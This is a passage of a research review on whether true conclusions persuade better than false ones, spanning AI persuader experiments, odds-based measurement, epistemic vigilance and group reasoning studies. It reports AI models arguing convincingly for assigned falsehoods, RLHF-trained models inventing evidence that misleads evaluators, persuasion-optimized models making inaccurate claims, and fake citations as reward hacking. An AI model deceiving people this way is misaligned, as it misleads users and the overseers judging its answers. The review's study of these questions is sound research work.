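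Claude's quiz results show the same reversal. Its deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by slightly more percentage points than its truthful ones raised it. But if we assume that truthful arguments never misled anyone and deceptive ones never corrected anyone, Claude corrected 41% of the people who would have been wrong and misled only 22% of those who would have been right.

Experimenters can try to isolate the effect of the arguments by giving some judges only the adviser's answer, as Jones and colleagues do in one condition. If these judges accept true answers more often than false ones, the true answers must be more plausible in themselves, and only an advantage beyond that can come from the conversation. But an answer alone persuades fewer people, and when few people are persuaded, a difference between true and false answers has little chance to appear. A conversation also keeps people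 thinking about the question for longer, so any extra advantage may not be due to the adviser's reasons.

### Percentage points and odds

Moving someone from 94% to 99% takes much stronger evidence than moving them from 50% to 55%, though both are shifts of five percentage points. The odds rise by a factor of 6.3 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Since evidence multiplies the odds, it makes sense to compare shifts in odds, or in their logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and have no ceiling.

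Measured in odds, Claude's apparent bias toward falsehood disappears. People answering the quiz alone were right with odds of about 2.4 to 1. Claude multiplied those odds by 1.99 when it argued for the truth and divided them by 1.92 when it argued for a falsehood. For human persuaders, the factors were 1.5 and 1.4. DeepSeek still did better with falsehoods, with a factor of 2.2 against 1.7 for the truth, but this gap is less striking than the one in percentage points, 17.5 against 8.3.

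However, these odds are calculated from averages, and averaging over easy and hard questions introduces another error. Suppose 95% of people get one question right on their own and 50% get another right, and a persuader exactly doubles the odds of whichever answer he argues for. He has no truth advantage on either question. Average accuracy starts at 72.5%, rises to 82.1% when he argues for the truth and falls to 61.9% when he argues for falsehoods. Falsehood therefore seems more persuasive in percentage points (a shift of 10.6 against 9.6), while truth seems more persuasive in odds calculated from the averages (a factor of 1.73 against 1.62). To avoid this error, the experimenter has to calculate the shift in odds for each question separately before combining them.

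Log-odds also magnify small differences near the ends of the scale. A judge who moves from 99% to 99.9% multiplies his odds by about ten, but people don't use a slider that precisely. If a judge says 100%, his odds are infinite.

### Choosing the questions

These corrections take the questions as given, but the experimenter's choice of questions can create or hide an advantage. Suppose she picks questions that only 30% of people get right on their own. The silent persuader now scores −40 points, so raw acceptance rates could hide a real advantage for truth. After the correction for plausibility, the bias favors truth, because accuracy has more room to rise than to fall. A persuader who doubles the odds of whatever he argues for would raise accuracy by 16 points with the truth and lower it by 12 with falsehoods. If 70% of people had got the questions right, the same persuader would have seemed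 better at deceiving, by the same margin.

Picking questions that the judges themselves have just got wrong is worse. Some of their answers will have been unlucky guesses, and the judges would correct a share of these on a second try without help. Persuaders who argue for the truth then get credit for that improvement. Testing the questions on other people first avoids this. Jones and colleagues tested theirs on 90 students, who got 47% of the answers right on average, though the rate for single questions ranged from 19% to 88%.

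Questions that many people get wrong may also be unusual in ways that affect persuasion. One question in the same study was on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size daily reaches half its day-ten size. The answer is day nine, though day five is tempting. Many people are wrong at first, but anyone can follow the explanation, and a persuader with the false answer has to argue against simple doubling. The language model gave up its assigned false answer in 54% of its conversations about the starter. A quiz full of such puzzles would give truth a large advantage that might not extend to subjects without short proofs. Before their last experiment, Jones and colleagues dropped the six questions on which the model gave in most often. That made the persuaders more consistent but also removed some of the questions on which falsehood was hardest to defend.

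Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that future experiments aim for questions that about half of people answer correctly. This would make the silent persuader's advantage zero and give truth and falsehood equal room, on average, to change people's minds. But a 50% average can come from a mixture of well-known facts and popular misconceptions, and a persuader may find it easier to correct the misconceptions than to weaken belief in the facts, or the reverse. Researchers could tell which by looking at the results for each question.

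## Why good arguments might favour true conclusions

A persuader who claims that the sourdough starter reaches half its final size on day five will struggle to convince people, because anyone can double a number and see that the claim is wrong. If false conclusions can generally be exposed by this kind of check, truth should have an advantage in argument even after we allow for starting beliefs. There is some reason to expect this from a theory in cognitive psychology that starts from the question of why people believe each other at all.

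### Why listeners check what they hear

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) begins with a conflict of interest between speakers and listeners. Listeners want information that is true and relevant. Speakers want to affect their listeners in some way, and do best by saying whatever is most likely to achieve that, whether or not it is true. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening no longer benefited them, and communication would collapse. People still listen to each other, so Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must be reasonably good at deciding what to believe. They call the mental mechanisms responsible *epistemic vigilance*, and compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust each other not to collide partly because everyone is watching everyone else.

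Listeners direct some of this vigilance at the speaker, judging whether they know the subject and mean well. Four-year-olds already prefer informants who have been right before, and expect dishonest informants to say false things. But even with training, people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, including lies told by three-year-olds.

Listeners also check the content of what they hear. To understand a remark, they have to recall some of what they already believe about its subject, so noticing a conflict takes little extra effort. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You also know that medical training takes many years, so you must doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. This check compares the remark only with the listener's other beliefs, so it favours true remarks only if those beliefs are mostly right.

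Some psychologists think people believe first and check later, if at all. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson and colleagues repeated the experiment with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", people no longer believed them automatically.

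However, the evolutionary argument implies only that listening benefits people on average, with the kinds of speakers they have usually encountered. Many of those speakers have a reputation to protect, because they will meet the same listeners again. A paid advocate or a language model may have no such reason to be honest, and the listener may have no track record to judge them by. Vigilance towards the source could easily fail with such persuaders. Checking the content depends less on who is speaking, so any advantage for truth with these persuaders would have to come mainly from that checking.

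### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

Vigilance also creates a problem for honest speakers, because a listener who doesn't trust them may reject something true. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, Barbara believes that their friend Steve has a new girlfriend, but Andy doubts it. Barbara mentions that Steve has been going to New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed this himself, and once he considers it, a new girlfriend seems more likely. Barbara has given him an argument, so he no longer has to rely on her word for the conclusion.

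Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *argumentative theory of reasoning*, which they set out at length in 2011, holds that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that convince other people and to evaluate the arguments other people produce. The theory explains why people look mostly for reasons that support what they already think. We should expect this confirmation bias in a tool for persuading others, though it would be a strange defect in a tool for finding the truth on one's own. Speakers can also be lazy, offering the first argument that occurs to them and improving it if somebody objects.

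Listeners have different incentives. They lose by accepting bad arguments and by rejecting good ones, so the theory predicts that they will be more careful. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber call the production of reasons "biased and lazy" and the evaluation of other people's reasons "much more objective and demanding". Mercier concludes that reasoning works better when people disagree more, because they then spend more of their effort evaluating arguments and less producing them.

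But people don't always evaluate arguments fairly when the conclusion matters to them. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found research more convincing when it favoured their own side. Mercier and his co-authors suggest that the bias enters when listeners start producing counterarguments, so it should be weaker when an argument is simple enough to convince them at once. That may be right, but on subjects tied to their politics or identity, people will usually have counterarguments ready, and they may then hold only the other side's arguments to a high standard.

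When everyone in a group already agrees, nobody has a motive to check the arguments, and the members tend to end up with more extreme views. *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a community of believers so hostile to dissent that even a neutral observer had trouble getting into its officially public meetings. So the theory does not predict that discussion always helps. Discussion seems to help when people share an incentive to get the answer right but disagree about what it is, according to *Reasoning and Argumentation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

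### Where truth comes in

Speakers are biased whichever side they are on, so any advantage for truth has to come from the arguments available to them. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so only true conclusions can have sound arguments in their favour. Every argument for a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a faulty step, which a careful listener has some chance of finding.

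A small model shows what this requires. Suppose that a share s of persuaders who defend the truth find a sound argument, and the rest use flawed ones. Persuaders who defend a falsehood always use flawed ones. The listener rejects a flawed argument with probability d and a sound one with probability a, and accepts the conclusion whenever he accepts the argument. He then accepts true conclusions at a rate of s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − d) and false ones at a rate of 1 − d. Subtracting the second from the first gives

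truth advantage = s × (d − a).

If half the persuaders for the truth find a sound argument and everyone else uses a flawed one, a listener who rejects 60% of flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones will be persuaded of the truth 60% of the time and of a falsehood 40% of the time. Truth's advantage of 20 percentage points disappears if nobody can find a sound argument, or if the listener can't tell sound arguments from flawed ones. It becomes negative if he rejects sound arguments more often than flawed ones, which can happen when he has false beliefs about the subject.

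Most everyday arguments are not proofs. Barbara's premise would be true even if Steve went to New York to see his dentist, so it does not prove her conclusion. Mercier describes how researchers have moved from judging arguments by classical logic to using standards such as Bayes's theorem, under which premises can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Truth may still have an advantage, since there will usually be more evidence for what is true. But when an argument need not be a proof, someone defending a false conclusion can palter, citing only the true facts that favour it. The theory therefore makes its firmest prediction about questions whose answers people can prove.

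### The Wason task and "truth wins"

Psychologists have tested that prediction by giving the same puzzles to individuals and to groups. They often use the Wason selection task. In one version, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the following rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

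Many people choose E and 4, or only E. The right answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 or the K could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have any number.

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that when David Moshman and Molly Geil gave people this task in 1998, 10% to 20% solved it alone, but 70% to 80% did so in small groups. Majority voting could not have produced this improvement. If one person in five knows the answer, a majority of a random group of five will know it only about 6% of the time. But at least one member will know it 67% of the time, so groups would do nearly as well as Moshman and Geil's if that member always convinced the others. Some groups probably also worked out the answer together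 when no member knew it at the start.

Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". If one member of a group understands the problem, the group adopts her answer, even if she is the only one defending it. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found this with mathematical problems in 1986. The pattern seems to depend on argument. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier report an experiment in which the correct but counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

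Laughlin and Ellis did not expect truth to win on every kind of question. They call an answer *demonstrable* if the following conditions hold:

- The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for finding the answer.
- The group has enough information to deduce the answer within that system.
- Members who can't solve the problem know the system well enough to recognise a correct solution.
- The member with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

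In the model above, the third condition makes d higher than a, and the last makes s high. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, describe demonstrability as a matter of degree. Algebra problems are near the high end, while mock jury verdicts and judgments of attitude are near the low end, where a group succeeds just by agreeing.

### Arguments or confidence?

The person with the right answer may win because she is more confident rather than because she has the better argument. In a 1997 study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs adopted the right answer when the more confident partner had it, but 7 out of 12 adopted the wrong answer when the more confident partner was wrong. In *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* (2013), Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found that confidence influenced group members more than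 correctness did, partly because the only member with the right answer often kept quiet if unsure of it. They also point out that few researchers have watched groups directly, so it is unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions.

Trouche and colleagues removed most signs of confidence by printing arguments on paper or showing them on a screen. They first gave 42 students in Paris three short puzzles. One was to find the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, though most people think of 10. After answering, each student read an earlier participant's argument and could then change their answer.

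In a second puzzle, given to 215 people online, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

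The table shows how often people changed their answers after reading an argument against them. The first row counts answers rather than people because each student solved three puzzles. In the third row, everyone read arguments for both answers.

| Experiment | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three short puzzles | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Linda puzzle | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
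| Linda puzzle, both arguments | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |
| Linda puzzle, arguments chosen at random | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |

These figures exaggerate the advantage for truth. The people who began with the right answer had solved a puzzle that most people fail, so a bad argument didn't persuade them. Counting only people who disagreed with the persuader beforehand creates the same problem.

One of the controls largely avoids it. Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. The answer to this version cannot be determined, so the usual intuitive answer is correct, and 26 of 30 ordinary participants with no special insight gave it. They read the same two arguments as before, but only one of the 26 changed to "yes", compared with 21 of 50 when "yes" was correct. Since the wording was the same, people must have been responding to whether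 the argument worked.

Even so, the false side had weak advocates. An argument written for a different question makes a poor case for a falsehood, and the other wrong arguments came from people who were sincerely mistaken. Someone who knew the right answer and wanted to hide it could probably be more persuasive.

The experiments give clearer evidence against confidence as the explanation. Among the people who got the Linda puzzle wrong, those with above-average confidence were about as likely to change their minds as the others (42% against 36%). People who thought they had a good reason for their wrong answer changed their minds more often than people who thought their reason was weaker, which nobody had predicted.

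Trouche and colleagues then let people argue face to face. Swiss students solved the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five, and the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which someone had started with the right answer adopted it, including four whose most confident member had been wrong. The researchers left out one group that had rejected the right answer because a widow might be neither married nor unmarried. Afterwards 39% of the students could solve two new puzzles of the same kind on their own, which they could hardly have done by deferring to a confident classmate.

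### When the truth loses

French ten-year-olds behaved in much the same way on two arithmetic problems. Of the 15 groups in which a member started with the right answer, 14 adopted it. On a third problem, only 8 of 13 such groups did. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He has paid €140 and received €160, so he has made €20. Many children said €10, because they counted buying the stamp back at a higher price as a loss that cancelled the first gain. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children with the right answer could do the sum but couldn't explain what was wrong with the other reasoning. If so, someone defending the truth may have to show where the tempting argument fails as well as give a sound one.

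In a 1993 study by Iris Levin and Sara Druyan, discussion made children's answers to a physics problem worse. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which 13-year-olds don't normally know about. Trouche and colleagues reply that people who lack the necessary concepts can have sensible reasons for a wrong answer, and that the children may have followed the better arguments available to them. Here d could be lower than a. Trouche and colleagues make a similar point about some probability puzzles, where arguments for the textbook answer persuaded people no better than arguments against it, and where experts had disagreed for years.

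Researchers can check most of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability in advance, for example by testing whether the children understand angular speed. If they instead concluded that an answer was not demonstrable whenever a true answer failed to persuade people, "truth wins" would be as hard to refute as Aristotle's claim that the speaker is to blame.

The more serious difficulty is that few questions outside mathematics and logic meet the conditions. Mercier and his co-authors say they deliberately looked for problems on which arguments were most likely to matter, and that success on these shows people *can* judge an argument by its content, but not that they usually do. There is evidence that more confident opinions have more influence when people estimate numbers or answer general-knowledge questions.

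Group size may also matter. Scientific American reports that in a later study by Laughlin, groups of three, four and five solved problems better than individuals, but pairs did no better than two people working separately. A consultancy also involves only two people, and one of them has been told what to conclude. The groups in these experiments, by contrast, shared an interest in the right answer and usually had several people who could object to a wrong one.

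### Truthful messages

*Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,607 participants in all, that tested truth's power to persuade outside such puzzles. In the first, people wrote short messages to convince others of a claim. The researchers randomly assigned them to use information they believed to be true, information they believed to be false, or whatever they chose (Setionago, 2026, *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*). In the second, GPT-3.5 wrote the messages under the same instructions. The third and fourth repeated this with messages meant to attract attention. Other people then rated all the messages.

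Messages meant to be true were more persuasive than messages meant to be false, whether people or GPT-3.5 had written them. The false messages often moved readers away from the claim. A message's persuasiveness depended mainly on how true it seemed. When writers were trying to persuade and could use any information, they mostly chose to be truthful.

But Fay and colleagues varied whether the *message* was truthful, not simply whether the *conclusion* was true. Their result suggests that a persuader will usually do better with honest material, whichever side he is on, but it does not show that the side with the true conclusion will win. The instruction to use false information may also have produced worse lies than a deceiver would choose, since he could mix a few useful falsehoods with a lot of truth.

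Truth did much less well when listeners had little to check. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) asked 100 students to record two 30-second videos each. In one they described a real story from the *New York Times*, and in the other they were meant to make a story up. They earned $10 for each video that convinced a viewer. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but viewers believed 56% and 52%, so the advantage for truth was 4 percentage points rather than the expected 16.

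These viewers knew that half the videos were false, so they had reason to be vigilant. Yet they rejected 48% of the false stories and 44% of the true ones, so in the model d was barely higher than a. A short account of an unfamiliar news event gives listeners few premises to test and no reasoning to follow, so they have to rely largely on the speaker's manner. Truthfulness mattered more in Fay and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their readers knew enough about the claims to notice when a message sounded wrong.

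Many people believe that truth persuades. In Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's survey of 1,011 Americans, 46% thought a buyer would believe a car seller who truthfully said that no dog had been in the car, while 27% thought the buyer would believe the same statement if it were a lie. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia suggest that this belief keeps people honest. When they offered students $20 for a convincing lie and $10 for a convincing true story, 67% told the truth, compared with 18% when students were paid the same amounts without having to convince anyone.

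Mistaken beliefs probably explain only a small part of that difference. Having to convince somebody lowers the expected gain from lying from $10 to $4.80, even for a student who knows the real success rates. With the rates the first group of students expected, the gain falls a little further, to $3.50. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia need some risk aversion and a moderate dislike of lying to explain the choices.

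People seem to make the opposite mistake about group discussion. In six studies by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, participants estimated how well individuals and groups would do on the Wason task. Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers and even psychologists of reasoning all underestimated how much discussion would help. Someone who knows the truth may therefore expect too much from stating it and too little from arguing for it. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia warn that, as a result, honest speakers could put too little effort into making themselves credible.

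## Influences on belief that work equally well for falsehoods

Speakers can make people more likely to believe a claim by repeating it, stating it simply and sounding sure of it, and liars can do this as easily as honest speakers. Arguments give truth an advantage only because listeners reject flawed arguments more often than sound ones, and that difference has less effect on what listeners believe when they also have other reasons to agree.

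### Repetition and ease

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 plausible statements on subjects such as politics and sport, and asked how sure they were that each was true or false. Few college students would have known the answers. Participants did this three times, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated each time. They became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, even though nobody had given them any evidence in the meantime. Their ratings of the other statements did not change. Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*. A meta-analysis by Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

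An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), *The truth about the truth*, distinguishes two ways to measure the effect. A researcher can compare ratings of the same statement the first and second time people encounter it, or compare ratings of repeated statements with ratings of new ones. The second method can show a difference even if nobody has become more convinced of anything, because new statements may look doubtful next to familiar ones. The first comparison matters more for persuasion, and Hasher and colleagues found that ratings rose when measured that way.

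Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew better. They used statements such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth, and checked afterwards what each participant knew. They call the effect "knowledge neglect", meaning that people had the relevant knowledge but sometimes went by how easy the statement was to take in. But people can rate a false statement as truer without believing it. Someone who is nearly sure that the Pacific is larger may become slightly less sure and still give the right answer.

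Psychologists call this ease of processing *fluency*, and repetition is only one way to produce it. Marsh and Yang review several others in *Believing Things That Are Not True*. People rate "Osorno is in Chile" as truer in bold print than in faint print. They find "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" more accurate than the same saying ending in "unmasks". They are more likely to believe that macadamias belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when they see a photograph of macadamia nuts, which shows nothing about peaches. Reading a related paragraph beforehand has a similar effect, so an adviser might make a claim more believable just by discussing related matters first.

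Trusting fluency is usually sensible. Marsh and Yang cite Christian Unkelbach's explanation that people encounter any one true statement more often than any one of its many false alternatives. Most Americans have heard many times that Washington is their capital and have never heard that it is Lompoc. Trusting fluency misleads people when a persuader controls what they hear. Listeners also treat a claim repeated by one source much like a claim made by several, so an adviser who says something eight times may gain some of the credibility that eight independent advisers would have.

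### Confidence and attention

Suppose a friend says "I'm certain" about 80% of the answers she gets right and 20% of those she gets wrong. Hearing her say it should multiply your odds that she is right by four. She has two reasons not to say it carelessly, because she doesn't want to mislead you and you would trust her less if she were often certain and wrong. A persuader with an assigned answer may have neither. If he says "I'm certain" every time, his saying it is no evidence that he is right. But if you respond to it as you would to your friend, you will still multiply your odds by four, whether his answer is true or false.

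Some people seem to make this mistake. Zarnoth and Sniezek's pairs often adopted a wrong answer when the more confident partner held it, and Claude's expressed conviction may be one reason it outdid the human persuaders in the quiz. Language models make the mistake too. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes experiments in which a user disputed a model's answer in various ways. The user persuaded models most often, 84.5% of the time, by casually claiming to be sure. But this approach had one of the lowest correction rates, 17.1%, because the models gave up right answers as well as wrong ones.

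Such cues should matter most when people are not thinking hard. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model* (1986) has two routes to persuasion. People who are motivated and able to think about a message follow the central route and weigh its arguments. Others follow the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's manner. Any advantage truth gains from people checking arguments therefore depends on listeners following the central route.

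Distraction can make people more easily influenced by statements they have been told are false. Marsh and Yang describe a 1993 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in which people read reports of robberies and recommended prison sentences. The researchers told readers that statements in black were true and those in red were false. Readers doing a second task at the same time gave longer sentences when the red statements made the crime sound worse, for instance by giving the robber a gun. Sperber and colleagues' objection to the experiment with Hopi words is harder to make here, since a gun obviously matters when deciding a prison sentence.

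### What an equal push does to the truth advantage

Suppose that persuaders who rely on argument alone convince judges of 50% of truths and 20% of falsehoods. The odds of acceptance are 1 to 1 for a truth and 1 to 4 for a falsehood. Now suppose the persuaders also sound certain, and that this multiplies the odds of acceptance by four for truths and falsehoods alike. In log-odds, it adds about 1.39 to each. Repetition and smooth prose might each have a similar effect. The last column of the table assumes that a persuader is equally likely to be defending a truth or a falsehood.

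| Change to the odds of acceptance | Truths accepted | Falsehoods accepted | Difference (points) | Ratio | Chance that an accepted answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 4 | 20% | 6% | 14 | 3.4 | 77% |
| None | 50% | 20% | 30 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Multiplied by 4 | 80% | 50% | 30 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Multiplied by 16 | 94% | 80% | 14 | 1.18 | 54% |
| Multiplied by 64 | 98% | 94% | 4 | 1.05 | 51% |

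The arguments are equally good in every row, and the odds of accepting a truth are always four times the odds of accepting a falsehood. But acceptance can't rise above 100%, so truth runs out of headroom first and falsehood catches up. If the odds of acceptance start at a for truths and b for falsehoods, and the push multiplies both by k, then

ratio of success rates = (a/b) × (1 + kb)/(1 + ka).

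As k grows, the second factor approaches b/a, and the ratio approaches one.

The first push lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.6 but leaves the difference at 30 points. An experimenter who reported only percentage points would conclude that sounding certain did no harm, although a judge's change of mind had become much weaker evidence that the answer is true. A judge's failure to be persuaded becomes stronger evidence that the answer is false. A judge who is not persuaded should multiply the odds that the answer is true by 0.63 when there is no push, and by 0.29 when the push is sixteenfold. The top row shows the effect of general distrust, which makes persuasion stronger evidence of truth but leads judges to reject four out of five true answers.

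*Challenging the Evaluator* contains a real case of a ratio falling in this way. When the user only stated a different answer, DeepSeek-V3 gave up 60% of its wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. When the user gave a full argument, it gave up 97% and 70%, so the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.4. The full arguments favored the truth, since they multiplied the odds of the model giving up its answer by about 23 when it had been wrong and by about 6 when it had been right. The ratio still fell because the model was by then giving up nearly every wrong answer. More argument can therefore make a change of mind less informative even when it helps the truth more than it helps falsehood.

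### Persuasion by volume

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes language models persuasive. In three experiments, British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. The reported total of 76,977 participants counts some of the 42,357 individuals more than once. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also used a language model to extract and check 466,769 factual claims, and compared samples of its work with that of professional fact-checkers.

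A model's instructions made a large difference to how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, or 27% more. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's own views first, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Further training raised persuasion by as much as 51%. In the most successful method, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies at every turn, a second model predicted how much each would change the listener's mind, and the persuading model sent the one with the highest prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to raise the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of OpenAI's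 much larger GPT-4o.

The most persuasive methods also tended to increase the number of factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between the conditions they tested. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

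Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. The checkers rated 62% of that model's claims accurate when it had been told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing replies for their predicted effect lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in the open models. Training those models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them detectably more persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, a conversation contained 22.5 claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained roughly seven inaccurate claims and sixteen accurate ones, compared with about one and five in the average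 conversation.

The inaccurate claims probably did not cause the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, and it persuaded people no better than when it was told to use real facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, inaccurate claims also did not add to persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A chatbot that has to produce many facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and makes inaccurate claims as well.

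Political positions can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so these experiments can't measure the truth advantage, only the accuracy of the claims a persuader makes. They suggest that inaccurate claims do little to reduce persuasion when listeners have nine minutes and no easy way to check twenty-five facts. In the experiments by Fay and colleagues, false material often backfired, perhaps because its writers had to rely on it and readers could tell something was wrong. A few false claims among many true ones may be much harder to notice.

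It is unclear whether these listeners weighed each fact or were impressed by the sheer number of facts. Hackenburg and colleagues favour an explanation based on information, noting that participants reported learning more in the conversations that persuaded them more. If that explanation is right, careful listening did not protect them, because someone who carefully weighs a false statistic but can't check it will still be misled.

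### Training models on approval

Training can push a model to be persuasive even if nobody asks it to be. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people approve of. Earlier research had found that people tend to overlook errors in answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. People then had up to three minutes to judge each answer to a question and up to ten to judge each program.

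Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. The share of wrong answers about the passages that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, or from 47% to 70% with a different reward. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer, and its invented evidence was more convincing. One participant accepted a wrong answer about the funding of academic journals because of statistics the model had made up.

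Researchers have often cited this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with it. The training program cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model, which stood in for the human judge, never saw the passages. Neither could tell which answer was right, so the model could only learn to make answers sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

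The replication in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* covered only one of the three versions of the experiment and left out the part with human judges. The critics also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but fewer, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there. In a reply printed in the same piece, Wen and colleagues stood by their claim. They argued that such shortening is common in practice, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated real judges, who have no time to check long documents.

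The results fit the claim that rewarding approval makes a model more convincing but not more accurate when the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. They no longer support a general claim about ordinary training. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

### When falsehood gets the larger push

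Repetition and confidence reduce the truth advantage when both sides use them equally. An influence can reverse the advantage only if it helps falsehood more than truth. In the earlier example, persuaders convinced judges of 50% of truths and 20% of falsehoods. An influence that multiplied the odds of acceptance by four for falsehoods only would raise their rate to 50%, eliminating the advantage. If it multiplied those odds by nine, judges would accept 69% of falsehoods and still only 50% of truths.

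Fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement, could favour falsehoods on some questions. Familiarity usually makes true statements easier to take in, but sometimes the wrong answer is the easier one. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The wrong answer, that the ball costs 10 cents, comes to mind at once, while the right answer, 5 cents, takes some arithmetic. Someone arguing for 10 cents therefore starts with an advantage.

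Confidence could make a falsehood more persuasive than the truth if only the side arguing for the truth admits its doubts. Suppose a man consults two advisers. One is right but admits that the evidence is mixed, and the other is wrong but expresses no doubt. If he takes confidence as a sign of knowledge, he will trust the first adviser less because she was honest. An experiment in which the same model argues both sides under the same instructions would not detect this effect, because the model can sound equally certain on each side.

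Freedom to invent evidence is probably the most serious case. Someone who reports real evidence has to work with modest effects and conflicting studies, while someone who invents it can supply whatever the listener would find most convincing. The resulting argument may have no flaw except a premise that the listener can't test. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced only by checking, which takes a lot of work. If invented evidence looks tidier than real evidence, listeners may reject sound arguments more often than flawed ones, making the truth advantage negative.

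There is little direct evidence that inventing evidence makes a persuader more convincing. Invented statistics fooled at least one judge in Wen and colleagues' study, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. A persuader with the true answer can also invent evidence, but has less need to.

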